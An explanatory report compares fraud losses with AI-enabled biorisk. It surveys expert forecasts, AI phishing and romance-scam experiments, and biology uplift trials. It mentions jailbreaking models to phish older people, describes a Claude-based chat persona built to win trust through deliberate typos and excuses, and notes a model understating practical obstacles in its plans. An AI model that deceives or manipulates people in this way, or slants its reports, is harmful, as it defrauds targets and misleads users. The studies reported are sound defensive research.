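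At Gallup's central estimate of $68 billion a year, it would take Americans about 110 years to lose as much to scams as Cutler and Summers expected them to lose in output alone. With deaths and illness included, it would take about 235 years. The comparison overstates the harm from fraud in one respect, because someone else spends the stolen money, whereas output that nobody produced is gone. But it leaves out the distress that fraud causes. In Gallup's survey, 73 percent of people in affected households said the scam had harmed their mental health or wellbeing.

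### What forecasters expect

Comparing the two risks also requires a probability for a human-caused epidemic, and the historical record is too short to estimate one from. Past attempts to get one from experts show that the question needs careful wording. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent. Insurgents in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine in 2007, so such an attack arguably occurred, but nobody carried out the kind of catastrophic attack that most readers probably had in mind.

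The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed people about biological risks from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The participants were 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then said how their answers would change in 13 scenarios about what AI could do.

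The median expert gave a 0.3 percent chance without any assumption about AI, and a 1.5 percent chance if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Several other AI abilities produced increases of about the same size, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

The institute also asked about safeguards, using a different scenario in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a flu virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent in that scenario, and at 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and the law required companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. They also assumed that the most capable models would not be open-weight, which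 would be hard to guarantee worldwide.

*We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that only 46 of the about 1,500 experts the institute invited finished the survey. It took 5 to 15 hours, so many people may have been too busy. But those willing to spend that long on the subject could well be more worried about it than their colleagues. The post calls for a larger survey that does not select people by their concern. That would give a better picture of what biologists think, though it would not make their estimates more accurate.

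Righetti's risk model, which covers only deliberate epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups, produced similar figures. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave a median estimate of 0.1 percent a year at present and 0.6 percent with the more capable AI, slightly below Righetti's own figures. The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they were entirely separate, because the reviewers had seen Righetti's analysis and the Forecasting Research Institute had helped run a survey for Righetti's project.

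Other groups of forecasters have disagreed much more. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, the median specialist in biological risk put the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.8 percent, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The median estimates for human extinction from the same cause were 1 percent among specialists and 0.01 percent among superforecasters.

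### When the condition came true early

Most participants in the institute's 2025 study thought AI would not match the virologists on the test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after the participants answered. In its headline on the study, TIME wrote that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely.

A later survey gives some reason to doubt that reading. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues at the same institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, starting after August 2025. They asked how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was again 0.3 percent, although AI had passed the virology test months earlier and the definition of the event was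 slightly broader. If this group had shared the first group's conditional forecast, its median should have been closer to 1.5 percent.

The second group was not the same as the first, and some of its members may not have known about the test result. Passing the test may also have seemed more important in advance than it did once a model had passed and nothing terrible had followed. Asking people in advance what they would believe if something happened is a poor substitute for asking them again afterwards. TIME reported that the institute planned to ask the original experts again.

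The answers also varied very widely around the median. In the second survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, so someone at the top of that range thought the outbreak was 200 times as likely as someone at the bottom did.

The spread in these forecasts makes the risk hard to compare with fraud. If a human-caused epidemic would cost the United States as much as Cutler and Summers expected from Covid-19, a 0.3 percent yearly chance amounts to an average of $48 billion a year, which is not far from Gallup's estimate for scams. But the middle half of the forecasts would put the average anywhere from $0.8 billion to $160 billion. Many epidemics that meet the definition would also be much less severe than Covid-19, and the forecasts include laboratory accidents, most of which have nothing to do with AI misuse. The figures show that human-caused epidemics could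 cost as much on average as fraud, but not which costs more.

### How accurate the forecasters were

The second survey also included questions whose answers soon became known. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests how AI affects biological work, was running a randomized controlled trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without access to AI. Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters what share of each group would complete three core tasks.

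| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no statistically significant difference. Virologists gave the least accurate forecasts, though there were only 17 and the differences between groups could be partly due to chance. Their knowledge of the work may have made it hard for them to imagine how a beginner would do.

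Forecasters in the first study underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test of laboratory knowledge, while those in the second overestimated how much the AI of mid-2025 would help beginners in a real laboratory. Faster AI progress than expected is therefore not a good reason to raise every expert forecast.

After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the range of opinion narrowed considerably. The change was small given that the result had surprised most of them, but it is reasonable if they thought novices account for only part of the danger, or that newer models would soon do better.

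They also said in advance that their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5 percent of the other group. They thought a fivefold improvement in the laboratory would only roughly double the risk, since an attacker would still face other obstacles. They expected only 7 percent of the AI group to succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030.

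Statements of this kind are probably the most useful thing these surveys produce. No experiment can show how many people would attempt an attack or how far an epidemic would spread. On those questions, a group of informed people who give their reasons is likely to do better than one official's guess. But researchers can measure how much a model helps a beginner with harmless laboratory work. When they did, the result differed enough from the forecasts that many of the forecasters changed their minds.

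## Experiments on whether AI deceives people better

Researchers can study fraud much more realistically than biological attacks, because they can send people a harmless imitation of a scam and record who falls for it. These experiments bear on two separate claims. One is that AI makes each lie more persuasive, so a larger share of recipients are fooled. The other is that AI can deceive people about as well as a skilled person can, but far more cheaply.

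Most of the experiments use phishing, in which the sender of a message poses as a trustworthy person or organization to get the recipient to open a link or hand over information. Phishing tailored to one recipient is called spear phishing.

### Early trials around universities

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested four kinds of phishing email on 112 participants: an ordinary one aimed at Starbucks customers, emails written by GPT-4, emails people wrote using expert guidelines, and emails that combined the last two methods. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024), 37 percent clicked the link in the GPT-4 emails, and 74 percent clicked the link in the emails people wrote using the guidelines.

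Several members of that team then tested phishing emails on 101 people recruited around universities (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*). They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails and divided them at random into four groups of about 25. In the group sent an ordinary phishing email, 12 percent clicked. In the group sent an email by human experts, 54 percent clicked, the same share as in the group emailed by an AI tool that looked up each person online and wrote to them individually. When a person checked the AI tool's work, 56 percent clicked.

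The tie between AI and the experts rests on about 14 clicks in one group and 13 in the other. With groups this small, the true rates could differ by nearly 30 percentage points in either direction. Everyone in the expert group also got the same email, about a research project broad enough to interest people in many subjects, while the AI tool wrote a new email for each person. The trial therefore can't show how AI would compare with an expert who also tailored each message.

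Heiding and colleagues saw the result as a large improvement over the AI of a year earlier. Newer models probably helped, but the emails and participants had also changed between the two trials. The experts' click rate fell from 74 to 54 percent, though experts had presumably not become worse at phishing. A journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), has the same 101 participants and click rates, so it is not a second trial.

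### A field trial with 7,741 university staff

AI appeared less skilled in a much larger trial. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, worked with a German university that regularly trains its staff to spot phishing. They sent emails to 7,741 employees and counted the clicks.

| Type of email | Emails sent | Clicks | Click rate |
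| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a human expert | 100 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 2,166 | 79 | 4.1% |

The human expert, a senior researcher with experience of phishing, had the same information as the AI and seven minutes per person. Only 99 of the expert's emails were delivered, so the true click rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 34 percent, but even the bottom of that range is well above the AI's rate. One person wrote all these emails, though, and another expert might have done better or worse.

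Czybik and colleagues stress that AI personalisation nearly tripled the click rate compared with generic emails. Much of that gap arose because the AI could personalise emails only for staff with information about them online, while most of the generic emails went to staff without any, who clicked less. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have information online. Across three subgroups of these people, click rates averaged 6.8 percent for the AI's generic email and 4.9 percent for the human one. Personalisation therefore raised clicks among comparable people by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.

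The AI's 10 percent is probably lower than a determined criminal could reach today. The researchers used small open-weight models run on their own computers, partly to protect the staff's privacy. In a small side test, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets. The university had also warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming.

### When personal details help

The staff with the most information online were the least likely to click on the AI's personalised emails, at 6.3 percent compared with more than 12 percent for those with less. When Czybik and colleagues compared the emails with the profiles behind them, they found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and leave out the telling details. The staff with the most information online may also be more careful, although they were only slightly less likely than the others to click on generic emails.

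In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write phishing emails to 180 working adults in the United States at four levels of personal detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that someone said they would open the link rose by 28 percent, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. Details that matched a person's real routine made an email more believable, but wrong or vague ones made people suspicious.

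The participants knew that every email was fake, and they only said what they would do. The study is therefore useful for comparing levels of detail, but it can't predict how many people would click on such an email at work. It also included no emails written by people, so it doesn't show whether AI or a person would use the same details better.

### Older volunteers

Older people are a frequent target of fraud, but university trials mostly leave them out. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters to send one to three AI-written phishing emails to each of 108 older volunteers from two organisations in California. Twelve people, or 11 percent, clicked on a link. The rate per email was 4.5 percent (12 of 268). According to Carrier Management (2025), which reprinted the Reuters report, the team used nine different emails, and five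 of them drew clicks.

The trial had no comparison group that received human-written emails, so it can't show that AI deceives older people better than a person would. It does show that AI-written emails can get some older people to click, even when they have agreed to take part in a study about email.

The results also don't support a ranking of AI companies. Emails from Meta's model drew eight clicks out of 91, and those from OpenAI's drew none out of 33. By the rule of three, no clicks in 33 emails is still compatible with a true rate of about 9 percent, about the same as Meta's. The emails also used different stories, which could also have affected the click rates.

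### A week of messages with an AI partner

Some of the most damaging scams depend on a long relationship. In romance-baiting, a scammer spends weeks or months winning someone's affection, then steers them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) tested whether AI could handle the middle stage, building trust.

Researchers told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would chat with two people as part of a study of online relationships. One was an AI system that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its designers had it make small typing errors and wait before replying. The other was a university staff member with six hours of training. Both followed a seven-day plan based on real scams but kept the conversation platonic. Thirty-two volunteers started and 22 finished.

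At the end of the week, participants trusted the AI partner more than the human one. If there were no real difference between the partners, a gap this large in the overall trust score would arise by chance less than once in 100 such experiments (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust and weaker for reliability, where chance is a more plausible explanation (p = 0.076). On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent of participants (about ten people) and the human 18 percent (about four).

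This is the best evidence so far that AI can be more persuasive than a person, but the study's design weakens it. The AI recommended a productivity tool and the human partner a puzzle game, and some people may just have preferred the productivity tool. The human partners were also beginners. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and that many desperately need to succeed because they are victims of trafficking.

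The AI's attentiveness may explain much of the result. Participants sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the AI, and several praised it as a good listener. A university employee who messages participants as one of several duties can hardly match a program that is available all day. Workers in scam compounds, who keep up dozens of conversations at once, probably can't either. If so, part of the AI's advantage in persuasion comes from being able to give everyone its full attention at low cost.

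After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attributed this mainly to hindsight. However, some participants had become suspicious during the week but accepted the AI's excuses.

### Cloned and synthetic voices

Studies of voices mostly measure whether people can tell that a recording is fake. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) tested two judgements that matter in a fraudulent phone call. Listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80 percent of the time. They correctly recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two earlier studies, which used less advanced cloning, found accuracy of 70 and 73 percent.

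The 80 percent figure comes from an experiment with more than 200 speakers, most of whom the listeners had presumably never met. It therefore does not show that four in five people would mistake a clone for a relative, as is often assumed. A mother knows her son's voice much better than a stranger's, but she may be hearing it over a bad line while badly frightened. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review of research on identifying speakers, reports that a difference in accent also affects people's judgement of whether two recordings come from the same person.

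*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could tell AI voices from human ones in the opening lines of scam calls. Its 22 participants heard 16 short clips, half spoken by AI voices and half by people reading the same words. They were right 37.5 percent of the time. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

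A score that far below 50 percent suggests that something about these particular clips misled people. The only two human speakers were reading hesitations that the researchers had scripted, which may have sounded stiff. The AI voices were stock voices that did not imitate anyone. The study is good evidence that pauses and "ums" no longer mark a speaker as human, but a more varied set of voices could easily have given a different score.

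Live conversation is harder to test, and much less is known about it. Bhatti and colleagues describe ViKing, a system by Figueiredo and colleagues that connects a language model and a synthetic voice to the telephone network. In controlled experiments, it got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates. There is even less experimental evidence on live video, but former scam compound workers told Gressel and colleagues that brief face-swapped video calls were routine there.

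### Between a click and a theft

None of these experiments measured financial losses. After clicking, a phishing victim usually still has to enter a password or approve a payment, and the bank has to let the payment through. One of the older volunteers who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, told Heiding and Lermen about nearly losing money in a recent real scam, which the bank stopped by declining the transaction.

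The experiments also excluded some technical defences. Czybik and colleagues had the university's spam filter let their emails through so that it would not distort the results. This probably made little difference, because the filter caught only one of 3,949 emails when they tested it separately. The harmless app in the romance-baiting experiment was a much smaller request than a transfer of savings, and it did not involve a bank.

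Volunteers differ from real targets, which biases the results in both directions. People who expect a phishing exercise are more careful than usual, so the field trial probably understates how often staff would click on links in a real attack. In the romance-baiting experiment, participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, while a real target can ignore the first message. The experiment doesn't measure how many people an AI could draw into a conversation.

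### More persuasive, or just cheaper?

The evidence that AI makes deception cheaper is considerably stronger than the evidence that it deceives better than a skilled person. In the three phishing trials that compared AI with experts, AI did about half as well in one, equally well in another and less than half as well in the third. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models (2024)* describes another large comparison, among about 9,000 employees of a public university. According to Czybik and colleagues, it showed that AI-written emails can match human ones. AI was clearly ahead only in the romance-baiting experiment, which had 22 participants and compared AI with inexperienced people. All these trials used models well behind the best of late 2026, so AI may since have caught up with experts.

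In the trials, AI-written emails cost far less than emails written by hand. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes to research one person and write to them by hand, while their AI tool did both for about four cents. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to produce 4,010 personalised emails, or three cents each. At a 10 percent click rate, those emails would get about 400 clicks. For the same money, an expert paid $5.47 an hour, the low wage that Heiding and colleagues use in their calculations, could write about 190 emails. Even at the expert's much higher click rate, those emails would get only about 45 clicks.

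Without AI, however, most fraudsters would have sent everyone the same generic email, which costs almost nothing, rather than hire an expert. Going by the click rates for comparable staff, about 200 to 270 of those 4,010 people would have clicked on a generic email, so the AI added 130 to 200 clicks, at a cost of 60 to 95 cents each. That can still be profitable if enough of the clicks lead to a theft. Cheap AI can therefore make the average scam more persuasive without writing better than an expert, because criminals who used to send generic emails can now afford personal ones.

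Heiding and colleagues calculate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, but this estimate needs more caution. They had no good data on how often a click leads to a theft, so they used rates from online marketing, where 0.6 to 7.9 percent of clicks lead to a sale. They also counted 15 minutes of work for every ordinary phishing email and 30 for every expert one, although in their own trial they used a single text for each of those groups.

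If a fraudster can reuse a text at no extra cost, the paper's middle assumptions give an income of about 37 cents per ordinary email and about $1.70 per AI email, which is less than five times as much. An expert's email would earn as much as the AI's if one text suited every target. AI earns more when the targets are too varied for that, as they usually will be for a criminal who wants to reach thousands of people.

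The savings are less certain for long conversations. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds, most of them trafficking survivors. In one operation, 87 percent of the staff did the early work of finding targets and winning their trust, nearly all of it by text. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used AI every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. But none described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said the main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for an AI model. That may not last, since AI prices are falling and police raids make the compounds riskier to run.

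## Tests of whether AI helps people do biology

Researchers test models on written questions, give people harmless laboratory work to do with or without AI, and ask specialists to grade plans people have written with a model's help. They use these methods because they cannot imitate a biological attack as they can a phishing email. Results on how much AI helps have been very different from one method to another.

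### Models on their own

The best-known benchmark in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in 2025. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many of them with images. Götting and colleagues designed it to test what people learn from experience and cannot easily look up. They gave virologists questions matched to their own specialities and let them use the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1 percent, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent and did better than 94 percent of them.

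The scoring understates how much the virologists know. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it marks every true statement and no false ones. If errors are independent, a virologist who judges each of five statements correctly 74 percent of the time will get the whole answer right only 22 percent of the time (0.74⁵). With 90 percent accuracy on each statement, the score would be 59 percent. A model can therefore more than double the virologists' score without being close to twice as knowledgeable.

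Scores have risen further since then. Anthropic reported 58 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1 in its September 2026 system card, the technical report a company publishes alongside a model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives about 61 percent for OpenAI's newest flagship model on both the original test and a revised version that makes shortcuts harder.

| | Virology Capabilities Test |
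| --- | --- |
| Virologists with internet access, 2025 | 22.1% |
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | about 61% |

The latest models score too close together for their ranking to mean much. When Anthropic updated the software it uses to run the test, Claude Mythos 5 went from three points behind Claude Opus 5 to four points ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6 Astra by only about three points, and did worse than the older model on two of SecureBio's other biology tests. SecureBio concluded that there had been no "distinct step change" in biological ability. It ran the test with some safeguards switched off and did not score questions the model refused to answer, so the results indicate what the model knows, and an ordinary user would get less help.

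Models now match very skilled people on some computer-based research tasks. In one test, participants make predictions about harmless genetic sequences and produce new designs. Since 2018, 57 people from the top of the American job market in this specialty have taken it, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 performs as well as the best of them. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without further human guidance. OpenAI has not yet decided what result on that test would be worrying. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped laboratory, which few attackers would have.

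A written test leaves out much of what a beginner would find difficult. Specialists write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter, ask about them, and judge whether the answer is any good. Researchers have to test people to find out whether they can do this.

### The first studies with people

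Two studies from 2024 shaped the early debate. In one, Mouton, Lucas and Guest, at the research organisation RAND, had small teams play attackers and write attack plans. Some teams had a language model as well as the internet, and others had only the internet. Expert graders found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. The biologists who had GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on a ten-point accuracy scale than those with only the internet. Among the students, the difference was 0.25 points. Neither difference was statistically significant.

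These two studies are now mostly of historical interest. The models they tested were several generations behind today's. The participants only looked things up and wrote things down, so neither study could show whether a person with a model's advice would succeed at the biological work itself.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site ran a trial to test whether AI helps novices do biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

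The participants came to a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together modeled viral reverse genetics, which researchers use to produce viruses from known genetic sequences. The tasks used harmless stand-ins. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how to do it, and let them try as often as they liked.

The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before being randomly assigned to a group, so the groups started with similar skills. The researchers blocked AI tools on the other group's devices and network, and stopped both groups from emailing or messaging anyone for help. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample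 came from.

Before the work began, the team registered its main measure of success, which was completing the workflow's three core tasks.

| | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the core workflow | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |

The AI group did better at cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing outside the body, and succeeded about six days sooner on average. Its success rate was higher in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone they had assigned to a group. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached that step.

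### Why the result is uncertain

Only nine people completed the core workflow, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead by six to five. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI having cut the chance of success to about a quarter, which is hard to believe, and with AI having more than doubled it, which would matter a great deal.

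Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. Far fewer did. At the lower rate, if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

A difference that is not significant could plausibly be due to chance, but it may still be real. If AI made no difference to cell culture, a gap at least as large as the one in the trial would favour the AI group about 6 times in 100. Researchers conventionally call a result significant below 5 in 100, so this one narrowly missed. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7 percent against 62.5 percent) and was significant. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the people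 who kept coming may have differed between the groups in ways that random assignment can no longer balance out. The team also made many comparisons, and with enough of them one or two will be significant by chance.

To use more of the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. On the model's assumptions, there is about an 86 percent chance that AI helped at all. The team chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a comparison registered in advance. The upper end of the range still suggests that, for beginners like these, the AI of mid-2025 probably did not triple or quadruple the chance of success at a typical task.

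A 1.4-fold gain at every stage could compound into a large gain over a whole chain of stages. In this trial, however, the estimate from the same model for the core workflow was only about 1.3-fold, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

### How the beginners used AI

The participants' behaviour helps explain why the models' test scores did not carry over to lab work. They did use the models, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. But 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have commented on photos of their work. People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

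Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A beginner can probably learn a hand movement, or what healthy cells look like, more easily from a video than from a description. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group lost some faith in AI, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

In one of the harder tasks, the models often gave wrong technical details. A specialist might have noticed these errors before acting on them. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

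Hong and colleagues point out that their set-up was easier than a real project because the laboratory was already equipped, participants did not have to obtain materials, and some tasks were simplified and separate from one another. It was also harder in some ways, because participants had only eight weeks and could not study outside the sessions or ask a human for advice. The completion rate of 5 to 7 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often real attackers would succeed.

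The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. So did Sentinel Bio. AI companies benefit from results that make their products look safe. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the advance registration and blind assessment would have made it hard to bias the main result.

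Other laboratory studies have been much smaller or shorter. In a 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a harmless exercise. Some had a reasoning model, a type of AI that works through a problem before answering, and others had only the internet. The pilot was too small to measure the effect of AI precisely. It was mainly useful for practical lessons about running such a study, including how participants use the equipment and how much they learn from each other.

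### Large gains on a computer

Beginners gain a great deal from AI when the whole task takes place on a screen. Zhang and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners with and without AI on eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. The researchers had scores from experts using only the internet for four of the sets, and the beginners with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

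The beginners started from a low base, which makes a large ratio easier to reach. Someone who goes from 5 percent correct to 20 percent is four times as accurate but still wrong four times out of five. There were also few participants. Ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. Another 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did the longer computing tasks, usually one each. In a group of ten, a few quick learners could affect the result considerably, even if each person answered many questions.

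The models often scored higher alone than the beginners did with their help, so some participants must have missed good advice or overruled it. Hong and colleagues also saw people struggle to use the models well in the laboratory. Even with correct advice, beginners there still had to carry out the work themselves, whereas on a written test they could complete the task by copying down a correct answer.

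This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues measured help with knowledge and found a lot of it, while Active Site measured completed work, which takes more than knowledge. The gains on computer-based tasks still matter, because people now do some parts of biology on a computer, such as analysing data or designing an experiment, and these may be a growing share of the work.

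### Trials with trained biologists

AI companies have since published several new tests, mostly with people who have doctorates. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, the tests shifted to this group because Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training. The company's tests now focus on whether a model can replace experts or greatly speed up their work.

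For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that scientists had already published. The biologists had doctorate-level training but no background in weapons or defence. Graders looked in each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
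| --- | --- | --- |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview by itself | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview also did significantly better than six who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Even one critical failure makes a protocol fail, so the improvement alone did not produce a working one. It could still save time for someone able to test each step and correct the errors.

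Small trials are also noisy. The biologists with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those with the older Opus 4.5, although newer models are seldom worse at such tasks. The difference could be due to chance, or to the biologists with Opus 4.5 having four days in which to spend their 16 hours while the others had three. The model alone did about as well as the biologists who used it, which suggests that their training added little on this written task.

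In a separate trial for the same system card, ten people with doctorate-level training in biology used the model to plan a hypothetical catastrophe. Graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model's help. Specialists in virology and biological defence did produce largely feasible plans with it. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies existing expertise but does not yet replace it.

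The company has also asked panels of specialists to rate how much its models help, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). Biology experts gave both Mythos Preview, in April 2026, and Mythos 5.1, in September, a median rating of 2, which means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Experts can draw on experience that no automatic test can capture, but they may interpret the scale differently, and their standards may rise as models improve.

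A harmless exercise from September 2026 suggests that AI can narrow the gap between specialists and general microbiologists. Anthropic paired five biologists with people skilled in using AI and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher on average and noticed a trade-off that the model had missed. But the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best general team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. The evidence is suggestive at most, because there were only five teams and no group worked without AI.

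The newest results come from the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the graders' estimate that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. If the estimate is right, the model saves a great deal of time, but the graders were guessing, because nobody had done the work without it. They also gave the plans low marks for feasibility, and no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10.

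OpenAI found a similar weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra. It asked two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version without safeguards would suggest new dangers when given vague, open-ended requests, like those a person with little knowledge might make. Turner quotes their conclusion that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. This test used only two experts, and someone who questioned the model differently might get more from it, but Anthropic's reviewers also describe models that are better at summarising what is known than at inventing.

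### Is hands-on skill still the barrier?

Many biologists argue that the need for practical skill protects society from misuse better than secrecy does, because people learn such skill slowly and mostly from other people. The Active Site trial provides the best experimental support for this view. Its beginners had a fully equipped laboratory, more than 150 hours to work in it, and AI models that outscored virologists on a written test, but about 19 in 20 still did not complete the core workflow.

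But the details of the trial do not fully fit this explanation. Specialists had expected beginners to find cell culture hard because researchers traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants with only the internet succeeded at it. Wrong technical answers from the models were also part of the problem in one of the tasks that most participants could not complete. A better model could supply the missing knowledge without anyone needing more manual skill. Hong and colleagues note that newer AI tools built for biology already make far fewer such errors.

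Models may also be able to teach some practical skills by watching a beginner through a camera, but nobody has yet published a large trial of this. The cell culture result suggests that "hands-on skill" covers very different abilities, and that people can learn some of them from videos and repeated attempts.

### Are novices the right people to test?

If experts use AI better than novices do, a trial with novices may measure the effect where it is smallest. An expert knows what to ask and can discard a bad answer. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, the model tended to present optimistic plans and understate practical obstacles until someone challenged it. People who knew enough to do so caught more of its errors, while others built those errors into their plans. Experts are also much closer to being able to do serious harm, so even modest help to them might matter more.

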